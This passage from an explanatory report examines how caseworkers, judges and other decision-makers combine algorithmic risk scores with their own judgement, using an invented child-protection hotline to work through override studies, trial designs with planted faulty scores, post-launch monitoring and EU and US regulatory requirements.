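Discretion worked much less well in a study of bail, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared the results of judges' overrides to what the algorithm would have achieved. They used statistical methods designed for the selective labels problem described earlier.

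Of the judges studied, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

Random overrides can do harm. Suppose a screener at the invented hotline dismisses 100 referrals, chosen at random from those with a corrected score of 0.35, where the recommendation is to investigate. Of those 100 children, 35 will later be removed. With a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, as before, the dismissals give up a benefit of 105 (35 × 3) and avoid a harm of 65. The net loss is 40, equivalent to 40 needless investigations. Overrides do more good than harm only if the screener can pick out referrals where fewer than 25 in 100 children will later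 be removed.

The Allegheny County and bail studies tested different things, so they don't show that screeners are better than judges at rejecting bad scores. In Allegheny County, the computer had calculated the bad scores from wrong facts, and screeners could look up the right ones. In the bail study, the algorithm's inputs could be correct, and the judge had to recognise that a particular defendant would behave differently from others with the same recommendation. This is much harder, and most of these judges couldn't do it.

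The Colorado teams also saw correct scores, and they seem to have departed from them successfully. The designers had planned two advantages for them: the score left out the current allegation, so teams always had important information of their own, and their training made clear what the score did and didn't include. Grimon and Mills suspect that deciding in groups helped too, but their comparison of larger and smaller teams was inconclusive.

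A judge may find it hard to know which facts a risk score already reflects. If a defendant's criminal record has raised the score, a judge who also reacts to the record counts it twice. An agency can make this less likely by telling workers which information the score uses.

### The signals that field trials left out

These studies mostly compare workers who could see a score with workers who couldn't. None of them randomly varied whether a worker also saw a range, a missing-data warning or a list of reasons. The COMPOSER evaluation couldn't isolate the effect of marking patients as indeterminate either. The Allegheny fault is the closest to such a test because it changed how good the scores were, but screeners got no signal that anything was wrong.

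The Colorado trial can't show which part of the score mattered. Teams opened the tool for every family, so the benefit didn't come simply from opening it. But Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing a score, whatever its value, might have drawn attention to a family's history. If so, a well-calibrated score and a poorly calibrated one could have had similar effects, and the trial would provide little evidence about the value of calibration.

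One obstacle to testing a warning about unreliable scores is the number of cases a trial would need, because the warning affects only the cases that get it. If 15% of referrals got the warning, and it did as much good in each of them as the score did for the average child in Colorado, the average effect across all referrals would be only 15% as large. To detect that effect equally well, a trial would need about 44 times as many children as in Colorado, or more than 200,000.

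The agency could instead randomise only the cases that qualify for a warning. It would need about 4,700 children, the same number as in Colorado, but would have to screen about 31,000 to find them. The invented hotline has only 10,000 past referrals, so it couldn't do this alone. Several agencies with similar tools could run the trial together, or a single agency could measure something that changes sooner than injuries, such as whether screeners open the missing record.

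## Testing the signals before launch and watching them in service

An agency that can't recruit thousands of children for a trial can still test its displays on past referrals. The screeners' decisions won't affect any family, and the analysts can put faults into some of the scores to see who notices.

### A trial with planted faults

Suppose the hotline recruits 40 screeners, some of them from neighbouring counties, and gives each 48 past referrals to decide in a day. Every file contains the caller's report and the family's records as they stood at the time. The referrals come in four blocks of 12, each with a different display: the score alone, the score with a confidence statement, the score with a factor list, or the score with both. A computer randomises the order of the blocks and which referrals go into each.

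Screeners differ in how readily they investigate, so comparing each screener's behavior across displays takes fewer people than giving every screener only one display. But a screener who starts opening old reports because of a factor list may keep doing so in the next block. The analysts can check for this by comparing only the first blocks, which no earlier display has affected.

Three scores in each block are faulty. Some count another family's report, while others use correct records but belong to families who recently moved, a group whose scores run too high. A factor list can reveal the wrong report but not the miscalibration, so if it lowers acceptance of both kinds of faulty score equally, it is probably making screeners warier in general. Screeners should be told that some scores are wrong, as they should be in service, but not how many.

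The trial produces 480 decisions about faulty scores, half of them with a factor list on the screen. If screeners accept 60% of faulty scores without the list, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 47% with it. The real chance is lower, because decisions by the same screener tend to be similar. Testing whether the list and the confidence statement work better together than their separate effects suggest would take about four times as many decisions.

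Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, ran a similar trial with 150 loan specialists, who approved or denied simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI output, some saw a probability, and others saw only whether the probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. In theory, the 50% cut-off was the best choice, and the other two served as placebos. Specialists who saw the 50% version were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the probability, and about 7% faster.

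This evidence isn't enough reason for a hotline to copy that display. The loan specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, whereas a screener can weigh the caller's account against the score. The placebos are still worth copying because they showed that simplicity alone didn't produce the gain.

### Should the screener decide first?

If screeners record a judgement before they see the score, the agency can tell whether the score changed anyone's mind. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians and AI systems agreed in up to 81% of cases, but agreement alone can't show influence, because a clinician may have reached the same answer before seeing the AI's.

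With both judgements on record, analysts can calculate two rates:

correct switching = correct switches / cases where the worker was wrong and the advice right

correct resistance = correct refusals / cases where the worker was right and the advice wrong

Suppose screeners are initially wrong in 60 cases where the score's recommendation is right, and they switch to the recommendation in 24 of them. In another 40 cases, they are initially right and the recommendation is wrong, and they keep their judgment in 30. Correct switching is 40% and correct resistance is 75%. These screeners make more errors by ignoring correct recommendations (36) than by following wrong ones (10).

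Asking for a first judgement may also change the second one. In the student drop-out experiment described earlier, people who made a first judgement were more likely to accept wrong advice. The trial should therefore use the order the agency plans to use in service, or randomise screeners between the two orders if the agency hasn't decided. If screeners will see the score at once, a fifth block with no score shows what they would have decided without it on average, but not whether it changed a particular screener's mind about a particular family.

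For live calls, having screeners choose "investigate" or "close" before they see the score seems worth the few seconds it takes, provided that doing so doesn't make them accept faulty scores more often in the trial. Supervisors should watch for screeners who click the same answer every time to get to the score.

### Acceptance, the gap and the cost

Acceptance means that the final decision matches the score's recommendation. The analysts should measure it separately for sound and faulty scores, because a signal can lower trust without helping anyone tell the two apart. These are invented results for three of the displays:

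| Display | Sound scores accepted | Faulty scores accepted | Gap (points) | Loss per 100 if 25% are faulty | Loss per 100 if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 80% | 60% | 20 | 21.0 | 10.6 |
| With confidence statement | 65% | 45% | 20 | 21.8 | 15.6 |
| With factor list | 78% | 35% | 43 | 15.4 | 10.1 |

The confidence statement cuts acceptance of both sound and faulty scores by 15 points. Screeners trust the scores less, which a survey might record as healthy scepticism, but they are no better at picking out the faulty ones. The factor list hardly changes acceptance of sound scores but nearly halves acceptance of faulty ones.

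The last two columns show decision loss, measured in needless investigations. We assume that rejecting a sound score adds 0.4 to the loss, as closing a referral whose risk is 0.35 would (0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 1). Accepting a faulty score adds 1.0, as closing a referral whose risk is 0.50 would. In the trial, where a quarter of the scores are faulty, the confidence statement barely raises the loss. If only 5% are faulty in service, it raises the loss by nearly half, because most of the additional scores it leads screeners to reject are sound. The factor list's advantage also shrinks at that rate, from 5.6 to 0.5.

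If a needless investigation does as much harm as 20 hours of staff time, as in the earlier example, that 0.5 is equivalent to saving about 10 hours of staff time per 100 referrals. The list is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about six minutes to each referral.

These fixed penalties count every rejection of a sound score as a mistake, even though the caller may have given the screener a good reason for it. Once they have enough cases, the analysts should instead base the penalties on outcomes, with 3 points for each missed removal and 1 for each needless investigation. Screeners then get credit when they reject sound scores for good reasons.

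### An ideal decision-maker with the same information

Screeners may have a low loss because the cases were easy, or a high loss because nobody could have done better. Analysts can check this by comparing the screeners with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and combines it correctly.

Suppose screeners had recorded, before seeing the score, whether each of the 1,500 past referrals scored 0.23 worried them. They were worried about 600, of which 210 (35%) ended in removal. Of the other 900, 120 (13%) ended in removal. The ideal decision-maker investigates the 600 and closes the rest, for a harm of 390 + 120 × 3, or 750. Following the score means closing all 1,500, for a harm of 990.

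Now suppose the screeners investigated only 200 of the 600 after seeing the recommendation to close. They would find 70 of the children heading for removal and miss 260, for a harm of 130 + 780 = 910. Using their worry well could have reduced the harm by 240, but they reduced it by only 80. A better display or better training might recover some of the remaining 160. If the ideal decision-maker's harm had also been near 990, the screeners' worry would have added nothing to the score, and the agency would need better information rather than a better display.

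The analysts must derive the ideal rule from one set of referrals and test it on another, or chance patterns will make it look better than it is. The benchmark may still be too low, because screeners know more than "worried" or "not worried" can express.

### Which cases to automate, assist or leave alone

A similar comparison can show where a score is useful at all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements were true, with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o on the screen. For each probability x, they estimated V(x), the share of statements that people judged correctly when they saw x. Simply copying the model would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The agency should therefore automate cases where

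V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

When the model gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added a lot. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it. Agarwal and colleagues used V to predict the accuracy of several designs, then tested five of them on new participants:

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the model | 67.3% | 68.9% |
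| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The model alone would be right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the model therefore helped, but showing people the probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

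People gave the model too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model's confidence was 100% than when it was 50%, but this reduced effort had only a small effect on accuracy. An ideal decision-maker using the model's probabilities and the participants' own estimates would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the best design achieved.

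The method is attractive to an agency because it predicts how well untried designs will work. Its assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see isn't quite true. People without the model did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the model were also somewhat easier for people.

For the hotline, the agency would measure harm instead of accuracy. Closing every referral scored 0.06 causes a harm of 18 per 100 referrals. If screeners who see that score cause a harm of 25 per 100 because they investigate too many of these families, automatic closure would cause less harm. If screeners cause the same harm whether or not they see a score of 0.23, the agency could hide that score.

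I would be slow to apply either result to child protection. We can learn little from an average over low-risk referrals about the rare call in which a child is in immediate danger, and only someone who listens to the call can recognise that danger. A default that a supervisor can override, like Allegheny County's, still allows staff to act on what they hear. The fact-checking result also contrasts with the Colorado trial, where scores helped most when workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. But both findings may be right, because a case that puzzles a worker may not have a middling score.

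The best division of work between people and the model also changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best design would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the model alone.

### When higher confidence points the wrong way

A calibrated score can still be hard to combine with a worker's own judgement. Here are the removal rates for the 1,500 referrals from the benchmark example, with 700 referrals scored 0.35 added:

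| Score | Screener not worried | Screener worried |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 13% (120 of 900) | 35% (210 of 600) |
| 0.35 | 41% (205 of 500) | 20% (40 of 200) |

The 200 worrying referrals in the bottom row are the recently moved families from the multicalibration example. Screeners may be uneasy because these families have little on record. The score of 0.35 is right on average. But with a threshold of 0.25, a worried screener should investigate a referral scored 0.23 and close one scored 0.35, which no one could reasonably be expected to work out from the screen.

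Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, define a condition that rules this out. If h is the worker's own confidence that the event will happen and b is the model's, perfect alignment requires that

P(event | h, b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Alignment requires that when the worker and the model are both at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the event is at least as common in the first group. The worker and the model needn't give the same number, so alignment in this sense is different from the tendency, described earlier, for workers' confidence to drift towards the model's.

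Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez proved earlier that without alignment, a rational person who gives more weight to more confident predictions may never reach the best decisions, even if the model is calibrated. They also found that people made better decisions where alignment was closer, though that is a correlation.

The 2026 paper adds that alignment makes it easier to learn when to trust a model. With alignment, a screener with three levels of worry and 20 possible scores has to learn only three cut-offs, one for each level of worry, instead of 60 combinations. In the hardest cases without alignment, the total benefit lost while learning grows at least as fast as √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| is the number of levels of worry, |B| the number of scores and T the number of decisions. With alignment, the paper's method keeps the loss to about √(|H| × T × log T), regardless of the number of scores.

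These results assume that the learner finds out what happened after every decision, but a hotline screener doesn't. The agency's analysts could instead learn the cut-offs from old records. They could also remove the conflict directly by using multicalibration, which gives the two groups in the bottom row different scores. Building a table like this one requires the screener's first judgement, which is another reason to record it.

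### After launch

Full outcomes take two years, so the hotline's analysts need checks that give earlier warning. Input faults are the most urgent, because a broken database query can spoil every score from the day it happens. Suppose the hotline gets 100 referrals a week, and 40 of the families normally have no earlier referrals. With only chance variation, that number would usually fall between about 30 and 50. A week with 65 suggests that a data link has failed, as in Allegheny County. Analysts would also catch this problem by recalculating a sample of scores overnight and comparing them with the ones on the screen.

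The share of scores above the threshold also needs monitoring. It should be about 10%, or 40 referrals in four weeks, with the count usually between 28 and 52. A count outside that range doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, but it is a reason to investigate, because it could mean a data fault, a change in who is calling, or a new reporting law.

Analysts should track the abstention rate by reason and by group. If the share of scores withheld for missing jail records doubles, the jail may have changed its software. If it doubles only for families from one district, those families are losing whatever benefit the score brings.

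Checking calibration by group takes longest. In the meantime, analysts can count removals within three months and compare them with the three-month figure for past referrals with the same score. This comparison can mislead if courts simply start acting faster, so a difference is a reason to investigate but a poor basis for changing the scores.

For each override, the agency should record the direction, the reason and the result. The numbers are too small to rank screeners by how their overrides turn out. If a screener closes 20 referrals against the recommendation and 5 of the children are later removed, the true rate could be from about 10% to 50%, which is too wide a range to show whether it is above or below the 25% at which such overrides break even. Grouping overrides by reason gives larger numbers and more useful lessons. If closures marked "family already has a counsellor" go well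 and those marked "old history" go badly, the agency can use that in training screeners.

The hardest thing to monitor is the score's effect on the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the hotline starts investigating every referral scored 0.35, and the help that follows prevents 40% of the removals, so the removal rate falls from 35% to 21%. Analysts who recalibrate on these records lower the score to 0.21, which is below the threshold for investigation. The hotline then closes such referrals, the help stops, and the rate climbs back to 35%. Investigation can also lead to removals that would not otherwise have occurred, which makes a score that was too high look accurate.

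If the agency stores the score, the recommendation and the action with each outcome, analysts can compare referrals that had the same score but were treated differently. The selective labels problem makes this comparison imperfect. Hiding the score for a random tenth of referrals would give better evidence about what the score changes, with about 1,000 comparison cases in two years. It would also show whether the score's benefit had faded, but the agency would have to accept that those families miss any benefit from the score.

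### What European and US rules ask for

The European Union will legally require some of this work. Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for an agency to interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Neither article prescribes a particular display.

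An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both duties. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review. Annex III covers systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits and services or triage emergency patients. It doesn't name child-protection screening, so a European hotline would need legal advice on whether Annex III covers its score.

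Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the right to an explanation to the person affected rather than the worker. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. A list of factor contributions wouldn't be enough on its own, because it explains the score but not what the screener did with it. The amendment doesn't appear to postpone Article 86 beyond its general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

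US federal guidance on child-welfare scores imposes no equivalent duties. In March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) published a brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, that encourages agencies to adopt the scores. Its key points describe the models as more accurate and consistent than manual tools, and set no requirements for testing or monitoring. FREOPP, a think tank that supports the models, reports that the brief also says human judgement should remain central and acknowledges concerns about bias and transparency. FREOPP itself calls for independent review, regular bias assessments and repeated validation.

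Agencies that take federal money for this work face firmer conditions. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offers about ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 and requires every project to have a plan for monitoring its model continuously. ACF expects the plan to explain how the agency will set and review risk thresholds, including when workers can override them, and how it will "recalibrate" the model by re-examining the weights of its variables, which this field usually calls refitting. The monitoring conditions don't include checking whether workers can tell a sound score from a faulty one.
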